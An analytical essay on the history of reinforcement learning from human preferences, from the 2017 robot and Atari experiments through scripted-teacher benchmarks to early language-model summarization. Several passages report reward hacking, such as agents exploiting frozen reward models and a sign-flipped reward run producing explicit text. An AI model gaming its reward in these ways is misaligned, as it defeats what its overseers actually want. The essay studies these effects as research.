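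Christiano and colleagues cited this work but were concerned with scale. TAMER's designers had studied tasks an agent can learn fairly quickly. In some other methods, the agent learns only while a trainer is giving feedback, which is infeasible for an Atari game that takes thousands of hours of play to master.

### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues defined success in two ways. If a reward function generates the labeler's preferences, an agent trained on those preferences should collect nearly as much reward as an agent trained directly on that function. Where there was no such function, they stated a goal in ordinary language, had a person judge the agent's behaviour by it, and showed videos of the result. They noted that the method would be practically useful in the second situation, but most of their experiments belong to the first.

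The first experiments used eight simulated robot tasks. Five involved locomotion (a hopper, a walker, a swimmer, a "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant"), one involved an arm reaching for a point, and two involved balancing. Each task compared an agent trained on 700 human comparisons with agents trained on 350, 700 or 1,400 answers from a scripted teacher, and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Most of the human labelers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They took three to five seconds per comparison.

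With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, though their training was less stable. With 1,400 scripted labels, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model is easier to learn from because it assigns reward to whatever usually leads to high reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, except on the ant task, where they worked clearly better.

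The seven Atari games were harder. Human labelers made 5,500 comparisons per game. On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 scripted labels matched or nearly matched reinforcement learning. On Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained on scripted labels came close to that level but learned more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a good deal but never reached it. On most games, human labels worked as well as or slightly worse than the same number of scripted labels, and often about as well as 40% fewer scripted labels.

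People differed most from the scripted teacher on two games, Qbert and Enduro. With human labels, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent that explores at random seldom overtakes anyone, so it rarely scores. Labelers rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and their agent outperformed one trained on the true reward with the same kind of algorithm.

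These comparisons between people and programs are rough. Each human curve comes from a single run, while the other curves average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. A failure as complete as the one on Qbert is probably not due to chance, but a small gap on one game could be. Because time was short, one author labeled two of the eight robot tasks, the arm and the cheetah. The hopper's progress was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual schedule. Christiano and colleagues listed labeling errors, disagreement between contractors who worked on the same run, and labels bunched together in time as possible reasons for the shortfall on Atari, but did not separate their effects.

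The experiments gave much firmer evidence on the practical question, countering researchers who had thought human judgments too expensive. Training an Atari agent took about a day and cost about $25 in computing. Five thousand labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were similar, Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of labels further would gain little.

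### Matching the tasks and the labelers to the reward

The comparison with the true reward was fair only if labelers judged the same thing that the formula measured. Christiano and colleagues describe in their appendices how they matched the labeling and the formula to each other.

The researchers removed torque penalties, such as the walker's, from the reward formulas for the robot tasks. Nobody can see torque in a video, so they reasoned that a formula that penalizes it does not represent human preferences well. This was reasonable for testing an algorithm, but it meant that the test left out everything that matters but that the labeler cannot see, comparable to a mistake in an answer that only an expert would notice.

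Other changes made the test stricter. Atari games display the score, which the reward model could have learned to read, so the researchers covered it with a black rectangle. They also hid the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. In the standard robot tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls, so the agent can learn that falling is bad even if it never sees a reward. The researchers let the episode continue and added a penalty for falling to the true reward, so the agent had to learn about falling from the comparisons.

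The contractors who compared clips had instructions that closely matched the reward formulas. For the walker, they read that the first priority was for the centre of the robot to move to the right, and that if two clips were about equal in this respect, the one with the higher centre was better. This nearly restates the walker's formula, which rewards forward speed and staying upright if the torque term is left out. On Atari, the contractors first played the game themselves for five minutes, then received a list of good and bad events, such as shooting enemy ships and getting shot, that largely followed the scoring.

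The instructions also covered how to add up what happens in a clip. Contractors had to judge only the events they saw and ignore how the agent had got into its situation or how many lives it had left. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, they had to treat its play as average. For the robot arm, being near the target for a while and then far away counted as worse than staying at a middling distance throughout. Without these rules, people might well have preferred a clip that ended in a promising position. The rules steered them towards judging the partial return, as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes they do.

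For the ant task, the researchers told contractors to look first at whether the robot was standing upright and only then at its speed. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful for learning. People outperformed the scripted teacher on this task largely because the researchers had written that priority into the instructions. A scripted teacher with the same priority might have done as well.

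The experiments with contractors showed that non-experts can apply a stated criterion to short clips quickly and accurately enough to train a neural network. The eight robot tasks and seven games could not reveal what a labeler would want from a walking robot without a written criterion.

### What Christiano and colleagues examined

Christiano and colleagues allowed for imperfect labelers. They accepted ties and "can't tell" answers and assumed that one answer in ten would be random. They did not test that assumption. In their ablation experiments, which remove or change one part of the method at a time, none of the six alternatives they tried removed the allowance for random answers.

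The researchers also found that labelers were more consistent when comparing clips than when giving numerical scores, especially on the robot tasks. When clips were very short, labelers spent most of their time working out what was going on. Labeling time for longer clips grew in proportion to their length, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which this was the case.

The ablations used only scripted labels, nearly always 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. The paper's most influential finding came from an ablation in which the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout. The results were poor and sometimes strange. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

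The reward model had learned from clips of the agent's early behaviour and captured only part of the true reward, and the agent kept maximising that part as it improved. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback has to be given throughout training. This is convincing as a point about reward models, because the argument holds whether a person or a script labels the clips. But the scripted teacher's standards never change, so the experiment shows only that new behaviour needs new labels, and it cannot show whether a person's standards also shift as the agent improves.

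Three further experiments had no true reward. The hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to do backflips and land upright after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The cheetah learned to run on one leg after 800 comparisons. In Enduro, after about 1,300 comparisons, the agent learned to stay level with other cars much of the time, although changes in the background confused it.

These are the only experiments in the paper that resemble the situation the method was meant for, and they show that nothing in the training loop requires a known answer. But they are also the least controlled. The authors gave all the feedback themselves, so the people who taught the agent knew the algorithm and had chosen the goal. The evidence of success is a set of videos, which is probably enough for a backflip, since anyone can see whether the robot turned over and landed on its foot.

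In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalls that when he started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he considered using only synthetic feedback in the paper, to show that an agent could learn from a practical number of comparisons. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that using human feedback straight away would be more compelling.

The recollection fits Christiano's claim that he saw the work as a first demonstration, because a scripted teacher would have been enough for that purpose. It also suggests that the real people were included mainly to convince readers. An experiment designed to find out how human judgment departs from the formula would have included several runs per task and some labelers working without a list of good and bad events.

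### Nine games with more scripted labels

The follow-up study, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), came closer to such an experiment. It combined comparisons with recordings of an expert playing. Comparisons convey only a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time, and they are useless if the agent never does anything worth preferring. The recordings give the agent a starting point. An agent trained on both beat one trained only to imitate the expert on eight of nine games, and it played better than the human expert on Pong and Enduro. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring, an agent trained on comparisons alone made no progress.

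Scripted teachers supplied most of the labels, for the usual reasons of speed and objective scoring. Ibarz and colleagues used human labelers in only one of their training set-ups, with a single run for each amount of feedback. The people were also at a disadvantage because they labelled new clips only about every six hours, or once in twelve rounds of training, while the scripted teacher did so after every round.

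On most games people did about as well as the scripted teacher. They did better on Beamrider and clearly worse on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Ibarz and colleagues then asked why, and distinguished four possible causes of a bad score:

1. The reward model fails to fit the labels.
2. The agent fails to maximise the learned reward.
3. Labelers make mistakes.
4. Labelers want something other than what the game rewards.

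Only the first two can occur with a scripted teacher. To separate the others, Ibarz and colleagues compared reward models trained on human labels with the game scores, and also made the scripted teacher give wrong answers at various rates. People mislabelled between 5 and 10% of pairs. The standard allowance of one random answer in ten roughly matched this, since half of the random answers are right by chance, leaving 5% wrong answers on clear-cut pairs. Random errors at the human rate did little harm on most games, but they explain part of the poor result on Montezuma's Revenge.

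The rest came from what people were trying to teach. In Pong and Breakout, labelers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent could then gain by dropping the ball on purpose, because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, labelers penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction. This preference created "reward pits", places where the agent got stuck repeating something useless, although Ibarz and colleagues had thought it might give people an advantage in games that need exploration.

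None of this is random error, and a larger allowance for random answers would not have corrected it. It is early evidence, from inside the benchmark tradition, that people depart from the formula in systematic ways, though the evidence is limited to one human run per condition on a handful of games. Ibarz and colleagues called these reward models misaligned because they did not match the game's score. But the score reflects only one view of what matters in the game, and a labeler who does not want the character to die has not misjudged anything. Presumably no labeler wanted a passive agent either, so the training also failed by the labelers' standards, but the experiment could not measure that.

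The scripted teacher also had weaknesses. A comparison does not show how much better one clip is, so a choice between 10 points and 11 produces the same label as a choice between 10 and 100. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent never learned to come up for air. The researchers had replaced the end of the game with a small penalty, and the agent could more than make up for it by staying underwater and shooting. Comparisons also did not show how many more points the game gives for bringing divers to the surface than for hitting enemies.

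Ibarz and colleagues also tested the finding about online feedback more severely, in the experiment with frozen reward models that Leike and colleagues cited as an example of reward hacking. Each frozen model came from a successful run and had seen labels from the whole of training, so it should have made the task easier for a new agent. But the new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any of the nine games, and on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it exploited loopholes in the model and did much worse.

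When labels kept coming in, the agent still exploited the reward model occasionally and briefly, especially if the labels were noisy. As soon as it began to do so, clips of the behavior appeared in the comparisons, and the new labels corrected the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen, and they concluded that keeping a human in the loop prevents reward hacking in Atari.

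The word "human" goes beyond the evidence, because the researchers froze the best of several runs on each game, and only the scripted teacher had several runs. A scripted teacher recognises every loophole that lowers the score within a clip. A person recognises one only if the exploit looks bad, and the labelers who rewarded easy hits in Pong created a loophole themselves. When language-model developers later had to decide how much of the online procedure to keep, this result was better evidence about when to collect labels than about the people who give them.

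### Which account the record favours

The documents support Christiano's account of the assumption that a task has a known answer better than the idea that researchers inherited it without noticing. The 2017 paper has a separate definition of success for tasks without a reward and includes three experiments on such tasks. Ibarz and colleagues listed a mismatch between the game's reward and the labeler's as a possible cause of failure, then found examples. This work came before RLHF was widely used for language models. Christiano also recalls that he considered language the most important domain for this research. He tried a prototype with a language model in mid-2017, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. If he remembers correctly, robots and games were a place to start while language models were still too weak.

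The experiments assumed that labelers have a definite standard and make mistakes in applying it, and none of the researchers asked whether people have such a standard. Wilson and colleagues modeled the mistakes with a normal curve, Akrour and colleagues with a straight line and a threshold, and Christiano and colleagues with the Bradley-Terry formula and some random answers mixed in. Even Ibarz and colleagues, who found that labelers wanted something other than what the game rewarded, described this as a difference between the game's reward function and the human's. This is what one would expect if the assumption came from the theory of choice, where a hidden utility is the starting point and only the noise is open to discussion.

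The third assumption, a fixed environment, comes closest to fitting the inheritance account. Because the agent and its reward model changed during training, Christiano and colleagues chose a training algorithm that tolerates a changing reward model. On Atari, they also fitted that model to the latest 3,000 labels so that clips of new behaviour would have enough influence on it. Akrour and colleagues had written a few years earlier that an expert's preferences might also change during training, but the later experiments on robots and games did not pursue this possibility. The labelers in those experiments worked for a few hours from written rules, which gave them little reason to change their minds, and the researchers did not check whether they did.

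## Whether scripted teachers predict results with people

In the 2018 Atari experiments, people taught agents to value things the games did not reward. Robotics researchers nevertheless made the scripted teacher their usual test of new preference-learning methods. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) still call scripted labels "common practice" in evaluation and use them for seven of the eight datasets in their main comparison. Since 2023, several groups have checked whether scripted teachers are a good test by training the same system once on a script's answers and once on people's.

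### From PEBBLE to B-Pref

*PEBBLE* (2021), by Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel, aimed to reduce the number of comparisons needed to train a robot. Clips of an untrained robot give a labeler little to judge, so a PEBBLE agent begins without labels and earns reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. It then has varied behaviour to show when labeling starts. PEBBLE also trains on old experience many times, which reduces the amount of simulation needed. The rewards stored with that experience come from earlier versions of the reward model, so the software recalculates all of them whenever the model changes.

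With 1,400 comparisons, both ideas improved results on a four-legged robot. Human trainers also taught PEBBLE agents some new behaviours. The researchers showed these in pictures and videos, but for the measured results they used a scripted teacher that never made a mistake.

Later that year the same three researchers, now with Anca Dragan, called this kind of test unrealistic, their own included. In the four tasks of their benchmark, *B-Pref*, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot have to walk, and a robot arm has to press a button and sweep a puck into a hole. Lee and colleagues gave two reasons for not using people. People answer too slowly for researchers to evaluate many algorithms, and researchers can't access the reward function in a person's head, so they would have nothing to grade the agent with. In giving the second reason, they assumed that people have such a function.

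The benchmark replaces people with simulated teachers, all built on an extended version of the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta S_A}}{e^{\beta S_A} + e^{\beta S_B}}, \qquad S = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the true reward at step $t$ of a segment with $H$ steps, and β is the rationality constant. If $\gamma$ is below 1, earlier steps count less than later ones. The teacher gives the opposite answer with probability ε, and two thresholds determine when it refuses to answer and when it declares a tie. One of the six teachers is flawless, and each of the others differs from it in one way.

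| Teacher | Setting | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, everything else off | Always picks the larger sum |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Errs more often when the sums are close |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses one answer in ten |
| Skip | refusal threshold above 0 | Gives no answer when both sums are low |
| Equal | tie threshold above 0 | Declares a tie when the sums are close |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Judges mostly by the end of the clip |

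For the Myopic teacher, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about two thirds of the total weight. The thresholds for the Skip and Equal teachers are a tenth of what the current policy earns in an average clip, so they rise as the agent improves. If a walker collects 600 points over 1,000 steps, it earns 30 in an average 50-step clip, and the threshold is 3. The Equal teacher then marks two clips as tied when their total rewards differ by less than 3, and the Skip teacher gives no answer when both totals are below 3.

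Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method with every teacher. They scored each agent relative to one trained on the true reward, averaging the middle half of ten runs. PEBBLE did better in most settings. Both methods worked fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, which never give a wrong answer. On the four-legged robot, the Skip and Equal teachers were more useful than the Oracle, which has to pick a winner however small the difference. Both methods often did poorly with the Stoc and Mistake teachers. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had allowed for one random answer in ten, but this hardly helped when Lee and colleagues tried it on the walker with the Mistake teacher.

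Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) report in *Residual Reward Models* that PEBBLE succeeded in 72% of attempts at the button-pressing task with a Stoc teacher, compared with 99% for an agent trained on the true reward. A related method succeeded in 16% of attempts when 10% of the teacher's answers were reversed, and in 2% when 15% were. They explain that a Stoc teacher is unreliable mainly on close comparisons, whereas a Mistake teacher gets easy comparisons wrong as often as close ones, and no reward function can account for those errors.

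### Distortions of a known reward

The benchmark simulates each flaw in a teacher by computing the true reward of each step and then blurring, reversing, withholding or reweighting the result. None of the six teachers can therefore penalise a walker for dragging one leg if it moves at full speed. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no single flaw matches real behaviour exactly, and suggest combining several. A combination would still contain only information that was already in the reward.

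Most of these flaws would also average out with enough data. If a researcher asked the Mistake teacher the same question a hundred times, most of its answers would almost certainly favour the segment with the larger sum, and so would most of the Stoc teacher's, unless the sums were very close. Of the scripted teachers, only Myopic can consistently prefer the wrong segment, but people can too. The Pong labelers of 2018, for example, would have cared just as much about hitting the ball if they had been asked again.

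This limits what the benchmark can show about design choices. Lee and colleagues found that asking about the pairs on which the reward model was least certain worked best on the four-legged robot, even though the Equal teacher answered more of these questions with a tie. With people, uncertain pairs could well include some where one clip scores higher and the other looks better. A simulated teacher does not take looks into account, so the experiment cannot show whether the strategy would still be best with people.

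### The same tasks with human labels

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, questioned two parts of the standard formula that a scripted teacher satisfies by construction. One is that the reward for a moment depends only on what the robot observes and does at that moment. The other is that people add up the moments of a clip with equal weight. Kim and colleagues expected people to judge each event in the light of earlier ones and to be swayed by remarkable moments, such as a fall. Their model has the form

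$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\sum_t w_t^A \hat r_t^A}}{e^{\sum_t w_t^A \hat r_t^A} + e^{\sum_t w_t^B \hat r_t^B}}$$

where the learned reward $\hat r_t$ depends on everything in the clip up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip. A transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, computes both. If it ignores the past and sets every weight to 1, the result is the standard formula.

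The extra flexibility helped on a task without any true reward, where a simulated hopper learned from 300 human comparisons to do two backflips in a single jump. It failed with the standard reward model, presumably because a reward that depends only on the present moment cannot distinguish the first rotation from the second.

For the tasks that do have a true reward, Kim and colleagues trained the agent offline, meaning that it learns from a fixed collection of recordings and does not act during training. The labeler's three-second clips come from these recordings, and the reward model then scores every recorded step. Each row of the table averages results over four datasets, with eight runs on each. On the maze and locomotion tasks, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Robot arm results are success rates in per cent. The memory model uses earlier steps but weights all steps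 equally.

| Tasks | True reward | Standard model, script / people | Memory model, script / people | Preference Transformer, script / people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 59 | 26 / 20 | 39 / 24 | 50 / 49 |
| Locomotion | 84 | 80 / 62 | 86 / 71 | 80 / 84 |
| Robot arm | 79 | 77 / 73 | 73 / 69 | 78 / 75 |

In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. With human labels, the standard reward model led to a score of 20, compared with 49 for Preference Transformer and 59 for the true reward. The standard model reached only 26 with scripted labels, so most of the gap between 20 and 59 has nothing to do with who gave the labels. These scores may also be unreliable. An, Lee and colleagues (2023) left AntMaze out of their experiments in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* because they had found what they call a "crucial bug" in its software.

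Locomotion tasks provide better evidence that people and scripts differ. The standard model's score fell from 80 with scripted labels to 62 with human ones, almost entirely because of the hopper. The score dropped from 63 to 12 on one set of hopper recordings and from 80 to 58 on another, although individual runs varied widely. The walker's scores changed by at most six points.

The choice of teacher also affects which model looks best. With scripted labels, the three models were within about six points of one another on locomotion, and Preference Transformer had no advantage over the simpler two. With human labels, it led the memory model by 13 points and the standard model by 21. A researcher who tested only with scripted labels would have had no reason to prefer it for these robots. This difference is perhaps to be expected, since the model is meant to capture habits of judgment that scripted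 labels don't reflect.

Kim and colleagues also checked how often people and scripts chose the same clip, and described the rate of disagreement as "quite high across all tasks". In one pair from the maze, the script chose the clip in which the robot was nearer the goal. The person chose the other clip because the robot in the script's choice had flipped over.

The authors did the labeling themselves, arguing that control tasks need expert judges and that answers from crowd workers can be noisy. Expert labels are probably cleaner, but these experts knew the hypothesis and followed written instructions that deliberately departed from the reward. For the walker, they were supposed to mark down a robot that slipped or used only one leg, even if it had travelled farther. Some of the disagreement between their labels and the reward therefore came from the instructions, and is weak evidence of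 how often people make mistakes. All eight runs on a dataset used the same answers, so the variation between runs does not show how a different labeler would have changed the results.

### Gaps in both directions

An and colleagues trained robots without a reward model. In their method, a network learns to predict which of two clips a labeler would prefer, and the policy then learns to act more like the preferred clip than the rejected one. They compared this method with Preference Transformer combined with a standard offline algorithm, either IQL or CQL. Their main experiments used human labels, and they reported results with a scripted teacher only "for reference purposes".

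An and colleagues' own method and the IQL combination each performed about equally well with scripted and human labels. The CQL combination did far worse with scripted labels than with human ones, the opposite of the result for Kim and colleagues' standard model. Results with scripted labels are therefore not a reliable upper limit on results with human labels. The IQL and CQL combinations share a reward model and differ only in the algorithm that trains the policy, so the effect of replacing people with a script depends on that algorithm, even though it plays no part in judging clips. An and colleagues concluded that researchers should not treat the two kinds of label as interchangeable.

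Their results also show that such comparisons are noisy. For the hopper and the walker, An and colleagues used the human labels that Kim and colleagues had published, and they trained Preference Transformer with the same offline algorithm. They scored 60 on one hopper dataset, where Kim and colleagues had reported 85, and 43 on one walker dataset, where Kim and colleagues had reported 71. These differences arose with identical labels, yet they are larger than most of the gaps between people and scripts in the table above. An and colleagues' own runs also varied a great deal, so a gap on a single dataset is weak evidence.

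The 2026 study by Luu and colleagues has the most reassuring results for researchers who use scripted teachers. Their system starts from ten labelled pairs of clips and guesses the labels of thousands more from their visual similarity to those ten. In a supplementary test, they trained it on human answers for seven datasets. The average score was 78.6 with the scripted teacher and 75.5 with people. For the robot arm, they collected answers from four people who did not work in robotics, and no score changed by more than two points. The score on one hopper dataset was slightly higher with human answers.

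The walker accounts for the whole fall. Its score dropped from 66 to 59 on one dataset and from 108 to 91 on the other, while scores on the remaining five datasets rose by a fraction of a point on average. The human labels for the walker came from Kim and colleagues, who had marked down abnormal gaits. This may explain part of the fall, although Kim and colleagues' own walkers lost almost nothing with labels from the same source.

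A policy trained on recordings can do well just by copying them, so an average over offline datasets needs a baseline. In a separate experiment, Luu and colleagues set every reward to zero, and the resulting policies averaged about 54 over the same seven datasets. The scripted labels therefore added about 24 points and the human labels about 21, or roughly 87% as much. In the walker dataset with the large drop in score, half of the recordings show an expert, and a policy trained without reward information scored 101, compared with 91 for the one trained on human labels.

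The average also leaves out a hopper dataset on which Luu and colleagues could not use the script. They report that none of the methods they tried worked there with scripted labels, even in large numbers, so they used human labels in the main comparison and scored 91. On the same dataset, Kim and colleagues' standard model had scored 63 with a script and 12 with people. The two groups found opposite problems with the same data, which again suggests that the outcome depends on how the labels interact with the rest of the system.

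### People who could see the score

Cao and colleagues tested people in a setting closer to the original training loop, with an agent that keeps producing new behaviour. Their method starts with a rough reward, such as the distance between the robot's hand and an object, and learns a correction to it from comparisons. Five volunteers supplied 400 comparisons for each run on a task where a robot arm opens a window. They could see each clip's total true reward on the screen, as a reference for pairs they found hard to decide.

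This arrangement should have pushed the volunteers towards the script's answers. Yet Cao and colleagues show a pair of clips and report that most labelers in comparisons of this kind preferred the clip with the lower total. They explain that a clip that scores well can still look clumsy or indirect to a person. The example is evidence that people can knowingly depart from the formula, but Cao and colleagues do not report how often this happened over the whole study.

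With the volunteers' labels, the new method learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE, as it had with scripted labels on other tasks. The results with scripted labels therefore matched the human results on which method was better. Cao and colleagues used the window task only for the human study, so there is no scripted result with 400 labels to compare with the human one. Their main experiments on the robot arm used 5,000 or 10,000 scripted labels per run, and a method that looks efficient with that many labels may still be impractical when people have to provide them.

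### Cost, speed and repeatability

Researchers usually defend scripted teachers as cheaper, faster and more repeatable than people. The argument from cost is strong for online training, because each run produces its own clips, which need their own labels. *B-Pref* allowed 10,000 or 20,000 comparisons per run for its robot-arm tasks. Even with the smaller budget, comparing two algorithms on one of these tasks, with ten runs each, would take 200,000 answers. Contractors in 2017 took three to five seconds per answer, so people would need about 170 to 280 hours to provide them, and changing either algorithm would mean collecting new answers.

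Offline training is different because the clips come from fixed recordings. Kim and colleagues needed at most ten minutes of a person's time for most of their datasets and one to two hours for the longest. They used the same answers for three reward models with eight runs each, and An and colleagues and Luu and colleagues later reused them. A published set of human labels is also as repeatable as a script, since anyone can download it. Neither saving people's time nor repeatability is therefore much of a reason to rely on scripts alone offline. However, offline tests cannot examine online feedback, which Ibarz and colleagues had found to be the main protection against loopholes in the reward model.

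Kim and colleagues called for a new benchmark, arguing that results with scripted teachers can mislead. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues released Uni-RLHF, a benchmark with human feedback. Luu and colleagues cite Uni-RLHF among studies that required thousands of answers from people, which their own method is meant to avoid.

A script may still be good enough for finding out which of two algorithms is better. Scripts have a fairly good record on rankings. An and colleagues' method had the best average with both scripted and human labels, and Preference Transformer came first in the maze with both. Rankings were least reliable where the algorithms differed in how they model a labeler, as in the locomotion results, which is a serious limitation for research on learning from people.

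The similar averages in Luu and colleagues' study fit Christiano's view that the early experiments fairly demonstrated what people could teach. The hopper results fit the view that methods developed with scripted teachers can lose their advantage with people. The claim that random errors imitate human errors poorly also has some support. Reversing one answer in ten ruined a method on the button-pressing task, while real people's answers left Luu and colleagues' robot-arm scores almost unchanged. But these two results come from different tasks and algorithms, so the contrast is only suggestive.

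A weakness of all these studies is that their main scores come from the benchmark's own formula or success test, even when people supplied the labels. If labelers teach a walker not to hop on one leg and it slows down as a result, its score falls, even though they may have got exactly what they wanted. Kim and colleagues did have people judge finished agents in the maze, without knowing which model had trained them, and the judges preferred those trained with Preference Transformer. But every agent in that comparison had learned from human labels, so it didn't test scripted ones. To find out what is lost when a script replaces people, researchers would have to show labelers two agents, one trained on their answers and one on the script's, and ask which they prefer.

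## What language-model training kept, changed and dropped

Research on scripted teachers came too late to shape the first language models trained with RLHF. By the time PEBBLE and B-Pref appeared in 2021, OpenAI had published two papers on training language models from people's comparisons. The 2017 experiments therefore led to two separate branches of work, one in robotics that mostly used scripted teachers and one at OpenAI that applied the method to language and relied on human labelers.

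### From a prototype to a product

The move to language began almost immediately. In mid-2017, Christiano built a prototype with Alec Radford's help, using an LSTM, a type of neural network common in language models before the transformer. According to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he hoped to finish a version with language models in the first half of 2018, which proved far too optimistic. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and wanted to go on from RLHF to debate, started a larger team in 2018. Its first project took until 2019, and the team had to build its tools for large language models while GPT-2 was still in development. Christiano later took over the team. After a second paper, some members began applying RLHF to OpenAI's products, an effort Ryan Lowe ultimately led.

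Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei co-wrote both the 2017 paper and the 2019 one. When they moved the method to language, they therefore knew first-hand how it had performed on robots and games, including the endless Pong rallies when labels came only at the start of training.

### Cheerful prose and copied summaries

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Their first test was much like the robot tests. A classifier trained on Amazon reviews scored how positive a text sounded, and a scripted teacher used this score to compare continuations of book excerpts. The language model trained on 20,000 to 60,000 of the teacher's comparisons did nearly as well as one trained directly on the score.

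Human labelers then read an excerpt with four possible continuations, each about a sentence long, and picked the most "positive and happy" one. In a second task they picked the most vividly descriptive. The researchers used the Luce-Shepard rule to fit the reward model to choices among four options. Labelers preferred the text of a model trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original model's text for 88% of excerpts in the first task and 86% in the second. Extra labels brought no clear improvement. In the first task, labelers also preferred the trained model's text to that of a model trained on the review classifier for 77% of excerpts, so human choices worked better than the classifier even for a quality as simple as cheerfulness.

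Summarization was much harder. Labelers chose among four summaries of a Reddit post or a news article, and the largest runs used 60,000 choices. Labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's in 96% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 91% on news, and to human-written summaries in 96% and 84%. These results worried Ziegler and colleagues because the model had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news, though it skipped greetings and other preambles. Labelers even preferred the first three sentences of the source to the trained model's summary, in 55% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 60% on news.

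Copying has an advantage in accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 of the model's summaries from each of two sources and found 26 and 29 accurate, compared with 6 from each for the original model. They had told labelers to penalise inaccuracy and had not mentioned copying, but they did not think these instructions explained why labelers ranked copied sentences so far above human-written summaries. The labelers were consistent rather than careless, like those who rewarded easy hits in Pong, but the researchers suspected them of taking a shortcut, because checking whether a sentence appears in the article takes far less time than judging whether a summary is good.

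Labelers also had more room for honest disagreement about summaries than about a walker judged by written rules. Two authors agreed on the best of four texts about 60% of the time, and an author and a hired labeler about 40%, compared with 25% for random choice. A labeler may see that one summary contains an error and another omits the main point, but not know which is worse. In an earlier version, labelers rated texts from 1 to 10, but their ratings drifted during training as the model changed and they got used to its output.

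### The trouble with online feedback

For their main summary experiments, Ziegler and colleagues followed the 2017 procedure and collected labels throughout training. The software retrained the reward model 19 times as labels came in, and paused the policy's training whenever the labelers fell behind. They compared this policy with one whose reward model had learned only from labels on the original GPT-2's summaries. The policy trained with ongoing labels won 64% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 65% on news. On the style tasks, the two procedures performed almost equally well.

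The advantage on summaries may be partly chance. In the same evaluation, a model trained on 60,000 labels lost to one trained on 30,000 in 60% of comparisons on Reddit posts, and repeating a run with human labelers was expensive.

The practical drawbacks were more certain. A bug in the labeling, the reward model or the policy's training broke the whole process, and researchers found it hard to work on one part while the others kept changing. Scale AI, which supplied the labelers, often identified a careless worker only after that worker's answers had gone into the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues thought they had failed to detect the copying because the labels were used so quickly. They planned to switch to batches, in which researchers collect labels, fit a reward model, train the policy with that model frozen, and repeat with the new policy's answers.

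Ziegler and colleagues also found that labelers could do little to halt a training run that had gone wrong. In one run, a coding error reversed the sign of both the reward and a penalty that kept the text natural. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, in fluent English, while the researchers slept. The researchers concluded that any labeler should be able to stop the training, as a worker at a Toyota plant can stop the production line.

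### Closer supervision of labelers

The follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), used models with up to 6.7 billion parameters and concentrated on Reddit posts. The researchers switched entirely to collecting feedback in batches and put much more work into training and overseeing the labelers. New labelers went through paid training, where they were sometimes told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They could ask questions in a shared chat room, and some discussed disagreements with the researchers on video calls. Before reading a post, labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to say, which brought out ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. The researchers dismissed the labelers who performed worst.

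The researchers defined the task as writing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they hired labelers because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. On one subset, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Across the training data, labelers agreed with researchers in about 73% of comparisons. Random choice would give 50% here, so these rates are not directly comparable with those from 2019. When researchers had discussed a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion could therefore resolve much of the disagreement, or at least persuade people to drop it, and treating the disagreement as fixed noise loses that information.

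The supervision seems to have worked. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate such summaries. A larger model trained on feedback still won about 65% of the time after a correction for its longer summaries. Five hours of labeling had been enough for an Atari game in 2017, but the summary labels took thousands of hours, and reinforcement learning for the larger feedback-trained model took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics processor.

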